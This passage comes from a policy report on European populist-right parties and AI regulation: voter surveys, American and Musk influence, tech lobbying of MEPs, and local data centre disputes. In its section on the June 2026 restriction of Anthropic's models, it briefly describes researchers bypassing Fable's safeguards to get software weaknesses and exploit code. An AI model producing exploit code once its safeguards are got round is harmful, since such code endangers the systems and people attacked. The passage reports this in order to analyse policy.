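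Based on these results, Stone advises politicians to name American technology billionaires as the villain and promise an independent regulator with real powers. The report labels this advice separately from the findings. Stone also predicts that the first party to credibly claim AI policy as its own issue will gain a valuable asset. That prediction is hard to reconcile with how few voters rank AI among their main concerns.

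### Political values and support for regulation

*How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) looks at political values instead of parties. It uses a survey by the research institute NatCen, apparently the one described in NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (November 2024). NatCen recruits its panel by random sampling, which is sounder than relying on volunteers.

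Respondents chose from a list of things that would make them more comfortable with AI. Laws and regulations were chosen by 76% of the most left-wing third and 70% of the most right-wing third. On a scale from libertarian to authoritarian, 77% of the most libertarian third chose them, compared with 67% of the most authoritarian third. Populist right voters tend to be near the authoritarian end, so the 67% figure is more useful for understanding them than the 70% figure.

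These gaps remained small when Sippy and colleagues allowed for age, income, education, ethnicity and digital skills. Their regression coefficients imply that a one-unit move towards the authoritarian end lowers the odds of choosing laws by about 19%, which would reduce a 72% chance to 68%. A one-unit move to the right would reduce the same chance to 70%. Basic digital skills had a much larger effect, raising the odds by about 70%.

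Values mattered more when the state used AI. On a scale from −3 to +3, the authoritarian third gave police facial recognition a net benefit of 1.6, against 0.7 for the libertarian third. The authoritarian third was also mildly positive about using AI to decide who qualifies for welfare, while the libertarian third was negative. A populist party could therefore satisfy many of its voters by promising strict rules for companies and few for the police.

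The survey is limited as evidence on AI safety. People who said laws would make them more comfortable with AI might not accept slower growth or higher costs to get them, and the survey included no questions about frontier models.

### Germany, France and Italy

In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). Supporters of the AfD, the RN, Fratelli d'Italia, Reform UK, Vox, PiS, Fidesz and the PVV trusted the United States more than other people in their countries did. Supporters of such parties also tended to have less confidence in the EU, according to Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*.

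Because the EU supervises the makers of frontier models, a leader who took the deregulatory path could appeal to voters' existing distrust of Brussels by attacking the AI Act as a Brussels project. But the questions were about who should regulate AI, not how strictly, so an AfD voter who distrusts Brussels may still want someone to test American models. The survey also came before Donald Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland and cut off foreign access to Fable, either of which may have reduced trust in Washington.

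### Automation and the radical right vote

People whose jobs could be automated are already more likely to support the radical right, as Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found for industrial robots in 13 West European countries between 1999 and 2015. Fear for their jobs might therefore turn these voters against AI companies.

The researchers estimated which jobs a person with similar characteristics would probably have held before robots spread, because robots might already have pushed some people out of factory work. To measure each person's exposure, they combined this estimate with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots. People with greater exposure were more likely to support radical right parties, even when the researchers allowed for attitudes to immigration, tradition and globalisation. This is a tendency across large populations,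 and many people at risk vote for other parties or not at all.

Radical-right voters do not necessarily want rules on technology, however. Nicole Wu (2022) found in *Misattributed blame?* that American workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favour limits on immigration. A nationalist party can therefore gain from automation without mentioning it, and blaming machines might even distract from its main message.

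*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that Spanish workers who worried about new technology favoured slowing it down, but were no more likely than others to want compensation. But a demand to protect jobs could lead to a tax on automation or a ban on replacing staff, neither of which would make a frontier model safer.

Robots mainly replaced manual work in factories, but more of the risk from generative AI may fall on office workers and graduates, because language models can write, program and analyse. These people are less likely to vote for the populist right, and it is unclear whether losing work would change that. In Britain, Reform voters are not yet noticeably more worried about jobs than Labour or Conservative voters. HRreview's *Majority fear AI will threaten jobs, TUC poll finds* reports that 52% of Reform voters, 52% of Labour voters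 and 49% of Conservatives were worried.

Even so, fear of job losses from AI is widespread enough to become a political issue. In April 2026, 57% of the British public expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it created, and 22% thought this would happen fast enough to cause civil unrest, according to *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) by The Policy Institute at King's College London.

### How party leaders could change these views

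Voters often adopt their party's position on subjects they know little about, which saves them the trouble of studying the issue. Political scientists call the signal that voters take from their party a "party cue". These cues can end broad agreement in the polls even when the facts haven't changed.

The effect also occurs outside laboratories. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) were surveying the same group of Danes repeatedly when a party suddenly reversed its position on two welfare issues. Its supporters' opinions changed immediately and substantially, even when the new position contradicted their earlier views. These were familiar benefits that affected people's own incomes. Few voters have such a personal stake in how companies test frontier models, so they could be even less resistant to a party's cue on that subject.

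Arguments can still persuade voters who know that their party's leader disagrees. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested arguments about 24 policy issues on 4,531 Americans, some of whom were told that Trump or Joe Biden disagreed with the argument they were reading. The leaders' views often had more influence than the arguments did, but the arguments were about as persuasive with the opposing cue as without it. If Nigel Farage came out against AI safety campaigners, they could still win over some Reform voters, but they would start with less support.

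Diffusion's experiment named countries instead of parties, so it does not measure how party cues affect views on AI. But it suggests that Reform voters' answers are not firmly fixed, since three words about China changed them by 16 points.

American polling suggests how party loyalty could affect views of AI. In the Pew survey, as summarized by IT-Online, 54% of Republicans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. With Trump in office, Republicans may have been expressing confidence in him more than a view about AI. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the party's populists and its Silicon Valley allies disagree about regulation, so Republican voters also receive conflicting messages.

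Reform voters could receive conflicting cues too. In Diffusion's survey, 44% of them had a favourable view of Elon Musk, compared with 3% of Green voters, so Musk's opinion of an AI law might sway many Reform voters. Those who liked the idea of an independent regulator in a survey may also like it less if it comes from an opponent, as part of Burnham's Manchester Compact.

By staying silent on frontier safety, Reform's leaders therefore help preserve the present agreement among voters. If the leaders opposed testing, many supporters would probably follow, because supporters have few fixed views on it. Dismissing fears about jobs would be riskier for the leaders, because voters can judge those fears by what happens at their own workplaces.

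## Links to Washington, Elon Musk and technology companies

Party leaders can change their supporters' views of AI, so it matters who influences the leaders. The Trump administration, Elon Musk and several American technology companies have all courted populist right parties in Europe. Their influence is easiest to see on rules about speech on online platforms. There is little sign that any of them has changed a party's position on frontier AI.

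Agreement alone is weak evidence of influence, because these parties mostly disliked EU regulation before any Americans urged them to oppose it. It would be much stronger evidence if a party changed its position after the contact began, or gave up something it wanted.

### Pressure from the American government

JD Vance made two speeches in Europe in February 2025. In Paris, he told the assembled governments that he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI and not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. He also complained about what the Digital Services Act and EU data protection law cost American companies.

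Three days after attacking AI safety in front of governments, Vance gave a speech in Munich about censorship and elections that directly helped the populist right. He hardly mentioned AI. He accused European governments of suppressing free speech and criticised mainstream parties for refusing to work with the populist right. He also met Alice Weidel, the AfD's co-leader, nine days before the German election.

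The US National Security Strategy of December 2025 made this support official. *Inside the far-right network targeting Europe's digital rules* (Simpere, 2026) reports that the strategy calls the growing influence of "patriotic European parties" a cause for great optimism. The strategy also aims for American technology and standards to lead the world, particularly in AI. This is an ambition to sell American products, which a European party could share or resent regardless of its views on safety testing.

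The administration has pressed Europe hardest over speech. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Musk's platform, for misleading users with its blue check marks and for a lack of transparency. The administration then barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four campaigners against online hate from entering the United States. Simpere adds that it asked the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to choose European think tanks that would receive American funding to campaign against the Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act.

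In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American companies. Britain has so far resisted this pressure. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) notes that the country kept its digital services tax and banned under-16s from social media in June 2026, despite a warning from the American embassy about the burden on American firms. A £150 billion technology investment deal between the two countries is reportedly on hold.

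### Whether the pressure changed any positions

*Charting the Transatlantic Far Right Campaign Against Europe's Digital Rules* (Jackson, 2026) found nine documents, such as parliamentary questions and open letters, in which members of the European Parliament repeat Washington's complaint that the Digital Services Act is censorship. The 55 members who wrote or signed them make up less than 8% of the Parliament. Most belong to the Patriots or ESN, and six belong to the ECR.

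Three of the nine documents date from July and August 2024, before Trump won the election, so the complaint was already circulating in Brussels. American support has since given it new material. Christine Anderson of the AfD cited a report by a US House of Representatives committee in one of her questions. In another question, about American lobbying, an ESN member and a Patriots member wrote that all efforts to abolish or substantially relax the Act deserved support.

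The Rassemblement National has changed its stance more than most parties. In 2021 Jordan Bardella complained to the Commission about Google's "aggressive lobbying" against the planned Digital Services Act. The Patriots group, which he chairs, now runs a petition against the Act. In February 2026 the group co-hosted a summit with Trump allies on threats to free expression. American influence could explain the change, but Simpere also points to domestic motives: French courts have prosecuted several far-right officials over what they said, and these parties rely heavily on social media to reach voters.

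Nigel Farage's position changed less. He had already promised to repeal the Online Safety Act in July 2025, before he testified about British free speech to the House Judiciary Committee that September. Jackson found that Reform UK and the AfD were among the European organisations with the most reported contacts with American figures. The count relies on press reports, so it is biased towards parties that journalists watch closely.

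The AfD is the most likely case of American influence on AI policy, but it seems to be citing Trump as an example for a policy it largely held already. Edgar Naujok praised Trump's approach, and the party did the same in its June 2026 motion. However, the AfD was already asking for lighter burdens on companies in 2023, and it also wants Germany to buy less from America.

### Musk's support for the AfD and his quarrel with Farage

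Musk endorsed the AfD and, in December 2024, wrote an article for the newspaper Welt am Sonntag that praised the party's plans to cut taxes and regulation. He then interviewed Weidel live on X and spoke by video at the party's campaign launch in Halle. The AfD gained only a point or two in the polls between the endorsement and the election, so it is hard to credit Musk with its result.

Musk's support did not settle the AfD's view of AI. Five months after the election, the party asked the government about a moratorium on AI that can modify itself. Musk had signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so the AfD's question was closer to his position than to Trump's.

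Musk is an unreliable advocate of AI deregulation. In 2024 he supported a Californian bill, opposed by most of the industry, that would have required safety testing of the largest models. In July 2025 his company xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but rejected the rest as harmful to innovation. He is far more consistent in opposing the regulation of speech, and called for the EU to be abolished after it fined X.

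The quarrel with Farage was a real test of Musk's influence because money was at stake. The two met at Trump's Florida home in December 2024, and newspapers reported that Musk might give Reform as much as $100 million, which could have been the largest donation in British history. Musk wanted Farage to support Tommy Robinson, an anti-Islam activist who was then in prison for contempt of court and whom most voters dislike. Farage risked the donation by refusing, to keep his distance from Robinson, and in January 2025 Musk declared that Reform needed a new leader.

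Musk has since supported Farage's rivals. He spoke by video at Robinson's rally in London in September 2025, and in February 2026 he backed Restore Britain, the party of Rupert Lowe, a former Reform MP. This puts pressure on Reform from its right over migration and speech, but frontier AI played no part in the dispute.

### Meetings between companies and MEPs

Meta met far-right members of the European Parliament 38 times between the 2024 election and January 2026, compared with once in the previous term. The count covers the ECR, the Patriots and ESN, and comes from *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying. The report also found that Meta held four of these meetings in one week of December 2025, most of which mentioned the Digital Omnibus, and that a few days after the Commission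 proposed the Omnibus, Google attended a dinner in Strasbourg hosted by six RN members. By the end of March 2026, Meta's total had reached 55, according to Simpere.

The analysis does not explain how the organisations counted the meetings. The contrast between 38 and one is probably exaggerated, because for most of the previous term only members with particular roles, such as committee chairs and lead authors of reports, had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. All members must now do so. The groups to the right of the EPP have also grown. But neither change can explain why Meta has met the Patriots more often than the much larger EPP since August 2025.

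American lobbyists as a whole have paid these groups much less attention. *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* (Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario, 2026) draws on data from the firm MEP Analytics on about 2,500 meetings that American organisations held with MEPs after Trump's inauguration. The three groups have 27% of the seats but received 11.8% of the outreach, while the EPP received 35.6%. Meta was the exception, and Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory suspects that it is betting on the EPP to pass deregulation with the parties to its right.

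These figures depend on members declaring their meetings, and many members of these parties do not. Transparency International EU's *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* found that the Patriots accounted for only 4% of published meetings, although they are the third-largest group. Nearly 40% of ESN and non-attached members had published none. The true number of contacts with Meta and other companies could therefore be considerably higher.

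According to The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*, the Commission "firmly rejects" the claim that technology companies shaped the omnibus, and says civil society, small companies and academics had the same opportunity to contribute. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, denied that its own meetings with far-right members had increased and would not comment on its member companies' actions. Meta did not reply to the newspaper. Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU*, a page that collects companies' answers to such allegations, lists no response from Google, Meta or Microsoft.

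Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the omnibus with lobbying papers article by article to show the companies' influence. The Commission proposed to let companies train AI on personal data without asking for consent, which several lobby groups had requested. It also proposed to stop requiring companies to register systems that they themselves had judged not to be high-risk. But some of these ideas also had other supporters, including the German government.

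Most of these demands concerned data protection and high-risk uses of AI. Meta went further and asked the EU to pause the whole AI Act, including the duties on frontier models, but the Commission did not propose that. Meta is also the largest American developer that refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It therefore has more reason than its competitors to seek allies against the frontier rules.

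There is no good evidence that the meetings changed how these parties vote. The Patriots and the ECR wanted to go further than the Commission, but the AfD and the RN had made similar complaints about regulation in 2023, when Meta was apparently paying the far right little attention. In March 2026 the Patriots also proposed limiting one form of relief to AI trained on computers in the EU, which a party acting for American technology companies would be very unlikely to do.

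### Donors and the parties' use of generative AI

Technology companies have few ways to fund the parties in most of these countries. French law bans companies from funding parties and limits individuals to €7,500 a year. In Italy the limit is €100,000 per donor. Germany has no general limit, but it bars large donations from foreigners outside the EU, so Musk could not have made a large donation directly to the AfD.

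Britain has looser rules on political donations. When Musk and Farage met, it had no limit on their size, and a foreign owner could donate through a company that did business in the country. Reform's best-known large donor is Christopher Harborne, a British businessman in Thailand with a stake in the cryptocurrency company Tether. In 2025 he gave the party £9 million in a single donation, at that time the largest from any living person to a British party. He had also funded Reform when it was called the Brexit Party. His business interests fit Reform's support for cryptocurrencies, but they give him no obvious stake in how companies test frontier models.

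The AfD, the RN and the Lega have also been among the most active users of AI-generated images in European campaigns since 2024, according to *Why have far-right parties emerged as disproportionate adopters of generative AI?* by Sizoo, Che and colleagues. The paper reviews several explanations, including that generative AI is cheap, which helps parties with few members or little access to the traditional media, and that it suits campaigning that puts emotion before accuracy.

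A populist-right party that relies on synthetic images has a reason to oppose strict labelling, restrictions on political advertising and bans on AI-generated political content. It has no similar reason to oppose tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, unless the tests delay the release of tools it uses.

Populists' use of AI also brings them into conflict with the technology companies. Sizoo and colleagues cite David Rozado's 2023 finding that 14 of 15 political tests classified ChatGPT as left-leaning. Populist leaders could complain about this bias as they complain about social media moderation, and call for rules on political neutrality. They would have an American precedent for such rules, since Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 not to buy "woke" AI.

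### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Trump administration itself intervened against a frontier model on safety grounds. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The administration issued an executive order on advanced AI and security |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a few cybersecurity partners |
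| 12 June | The government barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived |
| 26 June | The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 worldwide |

The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

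The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same and called the order disproportionate. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

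Stanciuc described the order as a reversal of American policy. Sixteen months after Vance's speech in Paris, the administration had forced a company to withdraw a model three days after its release because of a possible misuse. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models for testing before release. The evaluation standard it is developing with the government is voluntary, so the arrangement is still far from the AI Act. But European politicians who call frontier testing a left-wing obsession can no longer cite Trump's practice in support.

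The episode was also about power, as Europeans lost access without being consulted. Fortune (2026) reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. According to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026), the European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners and called the episode another example of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty.

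This could have been an ideal cause for nationalists, but other parties took it up quickly. In Germany the Greens responded on 2 July with a motion that described the restriction as a wake-up call. *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues, 2026) called for at least €100 billion of European money for AI and related infrastructure, and for binding timetables to reduce the state's critical dependencies. In France a deputy from Édouard Philippe's camp asked the government about alternatives.

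It is unclear how most populist right leaders reacted to the June restriction at the time. The AfD submitted a written question about Mythos's hacking abilities four months later, in October 2026, so by then the party had at least noticed the danger. Marine Le Pen's proposals for a French AI industry would make another cut-off less harmful, but the RN had proposed most of them long before June. The restriction strengthened arguments these parties already used but did not visibly change their demands.

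### The cost of being close to Trump and Musk

Association with Washington can lose votes. In Pew's spring 2025 survey, only about a fifth of people in Germany and France and just over a third in Britain had confidence in Trump. Musk was unpopular too, and even among Reform supporters, fewer than half viewed him favourably in Diffusion's survey. In April 2026 Vance travelled to Budapest to support Viktor Orbán, who then lost the election. Orbán was already behind in the polls, so Vance's visit may not have harmed him.

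The dispute over Greenland in January 2026 showed how quickly these parties can turn away from Trump when he threatens a European country. Bardella, Farage, Meloni and Weidel all criticised him, Bardella most forcefully, but none of them broke with Washington for good. They evidently want American support on migration and speech without having to defend everything Trump does, and frontier AI would be an easy subject for showing some independence.

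They could find arguments for this on the American right. Senator Josh Hawley has proposed compulsory testing. In August 2025 he also opened an investigation into Meta's chatbots, after Reuters revealed internal rules that had allowed romantic conversations with children, and he later sponsored a bill to ban AI companions for minors. These family-values arguments would suit Fratelli d'Italia or Vox at least as well as they suit Republicans.

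Steve Bannon is a less useful ally, though he knows the European parties better. He spoke at the 2018 congress of the RN, then still called the Front National, and tried to build an alliance of European nationalists. But in February 2025 Bardella cancelled a speech at a conservative conference near Washington because Bannon had made a gesture there that Bardella linked to Nazi ideology. A French politician who wanted to limit superintelligence would gain little by quoting Bannon.

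### From speech rules to AI safety

American influence on these parties has so far mainly concerned speech and, to a lesser extent, trade. Jackson's search covered only the Digital Services Act, so it could not have found a campaign against the AI Act. But the visa bans, the funding for think tanks and Farage's testimony all concerned online speech too. Companies have lobbied over AI, but mostly about data and high-risk uses.

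The distinction may not last, because the administration complains that any European digital law censors people and discriminates against American firms. Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario report that Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, makes both complaints when he calls for the EU to scrap its digital rules. The complaint about discrimination could easily apply to the duties on frontier models, since most of the companies that have to comply are American.

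The Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models since August 2026. If it fined an American company for inadequate safety testing, Washington might well respond as it did to the fine on X. The AfD and parts of the RN could then defend the company by repeating what they already say about the Digital Services Act. Le Pen would face a harder choice, because she wants to free French companies from the AI Act but has no reason to want the same for their American competitors.

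## Local disputes over data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models, could bring AI into party politics before AI safety does. They take up land and use water and power, so voters are more likely to notice them than the laws that are the target of most American pressure on Europe. They also usually need permission from an elected council, and a planning application forces local politicians to take a position. Nothing has yet forced Reform UK to take one on frontier safety.

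The size of the projects explains much of the resistance. A 600-megawatt campus planned for Havering, on the eastern edge of London, would use as much electricity as about 1.9 million British homes if it ran at full capacity all year. *Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance* (Carbonez, 2026) describes mounting opposition across the country, including a September protest in Bideford, Devon, against an 850-acre AI data centre. A plan in Cardiff drew more individual objections than any other in the council's history, according to *Council accused of rushing controversial data centre plan* (Shipton, 2026).

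In October the council in Waterford, Ireland, refused permission for data centres in Kilmeaden because the area would have lost its "village character", according to The Irish Times' *Data centres plan in Co Waterford refused planning permission after backlash* (2026). Ireland has no large populist right party, so local opposition to data centres can succeed without one.

### British policy in autumn 2026

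On 17 September, the British government refused a national moratorium in reply to Cottle-Hunkin's petition, *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS*, which has more than 32,000 signatures. The petition asks ministers to stop approving data centres and battery storage outside AI Growth Zones, where the government promises faster planning and power connections. It also calls for an investigation into who finances each project and warns that losing farmland could endanger food supplies. The government answered that data centres were critical national infrastructure and that the planning system already protected landscapes and good farmland.

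Six weeks later the government offered communities something in return. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets five tests for data centres, on electricity bills, local investment, the environment, jobs and national security. The tests are voluntary for most data centres, but those that want extra government help as "strategic" projects must pass them and agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community, with spending linked to the size of the development. The government estimates that Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030. That is ten campuses the size of Havering's, and at full capacity they would use about a sixth as much electricity as the whole country does now.

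The chancellor, John Healey, defended this policy in November. He wanted to avoid the American "free-for-all" on AI and data centres and to keep health and security data in Britain, according to Jarvis (2026) in *John Healey says "we have to develop more data centres"*. He was arguing about the terms on which companies build, and did not want to slow them down. Days earlier, the growth minister had said that construction would continue as "essential infrastructure", Chen (2026) reported in *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*.

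In the United States, opponents stopped or delayed at least 75 planned data centres in the first quarter of 2026, according to analyse & kritik's *Opferzonen der KI*. Gerke called the votes on data centres at the November midterm elections a fiasco for the industry in *Absage an die Tech-Branche*.

Councils decide most British planning applications, but ministers can take over. In June 2026 a minister approved a data centre on green belt land, where planning rules normally prevent building, which disappointed the local council (Eichler, 2026, *Slough BC ‘disappointed’ by decision over green belt data centre*). The same month ministers took over the decision on a £500 million scheme in east London that Tower Hamlets had rejected (Eichler, 2026, *Ministers call in £500m Brick Lane data centre plan*). In September they did the same with a £9.5 billion project in Bedfordshire, where residents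 feared for wildlife (Hutchinson, 2026, *Fears for local wildlife as £9.5bn Stewartby data centre bypasses local council*).

A populist party could easily use these decisions to attack remote government without mentioning AI. It could also point to the industry's access to ministers. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations at ministerial meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. EuropeanPowell is a blogger who advised the campaign group behind the research. The group also found that the £20 billion ministers had advertised for a growth zone in the North East was an estimate of what companies would have to spend to use the site's power supply, not committed investment.

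### Reform UK and the Havering campus

Havering is the best-documented case of Reform UK dealing with a data centre. Reform has run other councils since May 2025, but six of the ten it won that month are county councils, which leave most planning applications to smaller district councils.

The dispute over the east London data centre began before Reform took an interest in it. DatacenterDynamics' *600MW East London green belt data center faces opposition from environmentalists* put the original cost at £5.3 billion and reported that countryside campaigners were "appalled". The leader of the council's Conservatives wanted a public inquiry. *Data centre development project sparks local strife* (Lepone, 2025) reported that local Reform representatives were also resisting the plan by June 2025. The council, then run by a residents' association, predicted 9,000 jobs and £13.5 million a year for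 the borough. The local Friends of the Earth group called the economic promises nonsense and said data centres belonged in industrial areas.

The council chose to use a local development order, which grants planning permission in advance for specified buildings on a defined site. ELF's *Green Belt at Risk* (2026) describes the council as both working with the developer on the project and being responsible for approving it. ELF, a legal charity, is supporting the residents who oppose the plan.

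On 3 March 2026 Havering Council's planning committee discussed whether to begin the public consultation. The council's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Strategic Planning Committee* (2026) record that the site covered about 219 hectares of green belt across four arable farms, with up to 340,000 square metres of data centre floor space. Residents had about a month to read more than 2,700 pages. Members tied 3–3 on extending the consultation to twelve weeks and again on waiting until after the May elections. The chairman's casting vote defeated both proposals. The committee then voted 5–0, with one abstention, to publish the draft order.

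Reform had no seat on the committee, but Keith Prince, a councillor who had left the Conservatives for Reform, attended and called the pace unacceptable. Andrew Rosindell, the Reform MP for Romford, visited the site a few days later. "A data centre is needed but it should be appropriately located," he said, according to The Havering Daily's *“Completely The Wrong Place” Romford MP Attacks Plans For Massive Data Centre* (2026). The Conservatives faced the same conflict, as Julia Lopez, the local MP and the party's technology spokeswoman, had taken up the residents' case in January (The Havering Daily, 2026).

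Reform won 39 of the 55 seats in May, according to Local Government Lawyer (2026), and Prince became council leader. He said his council had first concentrated on stabilising its finances and overdue roadworks, as reported in Waltham Forest Echo's *Reform must use Havering to show Londoners they can run the capital* (2026). Six months after the election, the data centre plan had not been dropped. TechRadar's *‘This is rural. This is country. Leave it as it is’* reported that the centre's projected carbon emissions were the highest of any planned or operating data centre in Britain.

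It is unclear whether Reform will adopt the order. Rejecting it would please the residents whom Rosindell promised to support, but a council short of money would lose a large source of business rates. Planning law also discourages leaders from promising a result, because committee members have to keep an open mind until they hear the case. Reform might find it easiest if a Labour minister took over the decision. If the minister approved the project, the party could oppose it and blame the government, while the council could still collect some of the revenue.

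### German municipalities

German municipal councils have power over data centres because a large project on undeveloped land normally needs a development plan, which the council has to adopt. Councils have a motive to approve data centres, since they depend heavily on a local tax on business profits. But if a company has sites in several municipalities, the law usually divides the tax according to the wages paid in each, so a data centre with few staff may bring in less tax for its host municipality than residents expect.

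Burtscher (2026) reports in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* that the federal government wants Germany's data centre capacity to grow from about 2 gigawatts to more than 4 by 2030, and criticises it for weakening energy efficiency rules at the same time. Only 319 of an estimated 2,000 data centres required to report had published their data under their own names in the new official register, so a council may struggle to check a developer's promises against the record of existing sites.

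Two data centres planned for Schuby, a village in Schleswig-Holstein, would have a combined capacity of 1,400 megawatts, more than twice that of the Havering campus. analyse & kritik, a left-wing monthly, calculated that this was seven times the peak demand of the CERN physics laboratory. But Schuby is a poor test of how the AfD responds to such projects, because the party has no seats in the state's parliament and it is unclear what its local members think of the plans.

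The AfD is much stronger in Brandenburg, where the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is building an €11 billion data centre in Lübbenau. The site once held a coal power station and the investor is German, so the project avoids two of the objections a nationalist party would be most likely to raise. There is no well-documented case of AfD councillors determining whether a data centre was built.

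### Meta's plan at Zeewolde

The Dutch town of Zeewolde was arguing over a data centre before ChatGPT was released. Meta wanted to build one of Europe's largest data centres on 166 hectares of farmland there and expected it to use 1,380 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Opponents objected to losing farmland and to an American company taking so much of the country's green electricity. The council approved the zoning plan by 11 votes to 8 in December 2021.

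The main local opponent of Meta's planned data centre in Zeewolde was Leefbaar Zeewolde, a party with no ties to Geert Wilders's PVV. It became the largest party on the council in the March 2022 election. Later that month the Dutch Senate urged the government to delay the project, and Meta suspended it. The company abandoned the plan in July.

The national government had already responded in February 2022 by announcing a nine-month halt to new data centres that covered more than 10 hectares and needed at least 70 megawatts, except in two areas in the north of the country. It later restricted such projects to those areas. The dispute changed where companies could build and helped decide a local election, but it did not lead to demands for rules on what Meta's computers could do. This is only moderate evidence of what would happen today, because the public had barely heard of generative AI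 at the time.

### Cheap energy, landscape and local control

Rosindell's position, that Britain needs data centres but this one is in the wrong place, lets Reform support growth nationally while opposing it locally. This works best in opposition, because a party that governs has to approve some sites, and Reform wants both faster planning permission and more power for counties and parishes. The AfD and the RN have a similar problem, because they want to attract data centres with nuclear power but rely on rural voters.

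Electricity bills could divide these parties further, because data centres can either raise or lower them. HM Treasury argues that new users help to share the fixed costs of the energy system. Suppose a country's grid costs £10 billion a year and its customers use 300 terawatt-hours. Grid costs then come to 3.3p per kilowatt-hour. If data centres add 50 terawatt-hours and need no new cables, the charge falls to 2.9p. But if connecting them adds more than about £1.7 billion a year, the charge rises above 3.3p unless the operators cover the difference. Data centres may also push up the price of the electricity itself. A party that promises cheap energy could therefore defend or attack the same project, depending on who pays for the connection.

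Reform could also oppose data centres as part of its campaign against net zero. Cottle-Hunkin's petition presents data centres and battery storage as a single threat to the countryside, and the government defended the batteries by citing its climate targets. Under the covenant, data centres are also expected to support investment in clean power. A Reform councillor could oppose a data centre for the same reasons as a battery site or a line of pylons, without having to mention AI.

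The EU may give nationalists on the continent another argument. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would remove obstacles to data centres, including environmental requirements, and triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years, according to analyse & kritik. Parties that complain about EU bureaucracy should like the removal of rules, but they may dislike the EU speeding up the construction of American-owned data centres on local farmland.

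### Whether local opposition spreads to AI safety

Most complaints about data centres have remedies that would do nothing for frontier safety.

| Complaint | Likely remedy | Effect on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of farmland or green belt | Build on old industrial land | None |
| Higher electricity bills | Charge operators the full cost of their connections | None |
| Water use | Recycle the cooling water | None |
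| Secretive dealings with ministers | Publish meetings and contracts | Small, unless disclosure extends to safety tests |
| Foreign ownership | Favour domestic owners | Little |
| Fear of what AI will do | Test or restrict the models | Direct |

Havering residents mostly made complaints of the first kind in the table. The Havering Daily reported that many did not object to data centres as such. If the developer moved to an industrial site, these residents would have no reason to keep campaigning, and a party that had won their votes would have no reason to take up model testing. Blocking a data centre in Britain would also do little to slow frontier AI, since American companies could train the same models elsewhere.

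Polls could test the link between local disputes and views on AI safety better than petitions or objections, which only count people who feel strongly enough to take part. A useful poll would ask the same people about data centres in general, a data centre near their home, and compulsory testing of frontier models. If Reform voters who opposed a local site were no keener on testing than other Reform voters, the disputes would probably not be changing their views on safety.

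The two causes could still meet. Residents' groups and AI safety campaigners both distrust large technology companies, and an MP who has spent a year fighting a data centre will know more about the industry than most colleagues. Alex Sobel's proposed emergency powers are the most direct link, because they would let a minister shut down data centres as well as AI systems. A politician who wants more public control over data centres could support those powers without accepting a theory about superintelligence.

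But the association could also harm AI safety. In Britain the Greens are already attacking Labour over data centres, and in October they accused it of being "charmed by corporate lobbyists". If voters came to see every restriction on AI as part of a Green campaign against building, Reform's leaders would find it easier to reject model testing along with other restrictions. Safety campaigners who joined local protests to gain supporters would run the same risk, especially where a data centre promised jobs. They might win over villagers who wanted to protect their fields but lose the support of residents in a nearby town who wanted the work.

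## How climate policy became partisan, and how far AI resembles it

The dispute over climate policy is the closest precedent for what might happen to AI safety. Both are technical subjects that rely on expert forecasts of severe harm, and Britain's main parties agreed on climate policy for more than a decade before they divided. People who object to data centres often make the same complaints as opponents of wind farms, which became a symbol in the much larger climate dispute.

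### From near-unanimity to a promise of repeal

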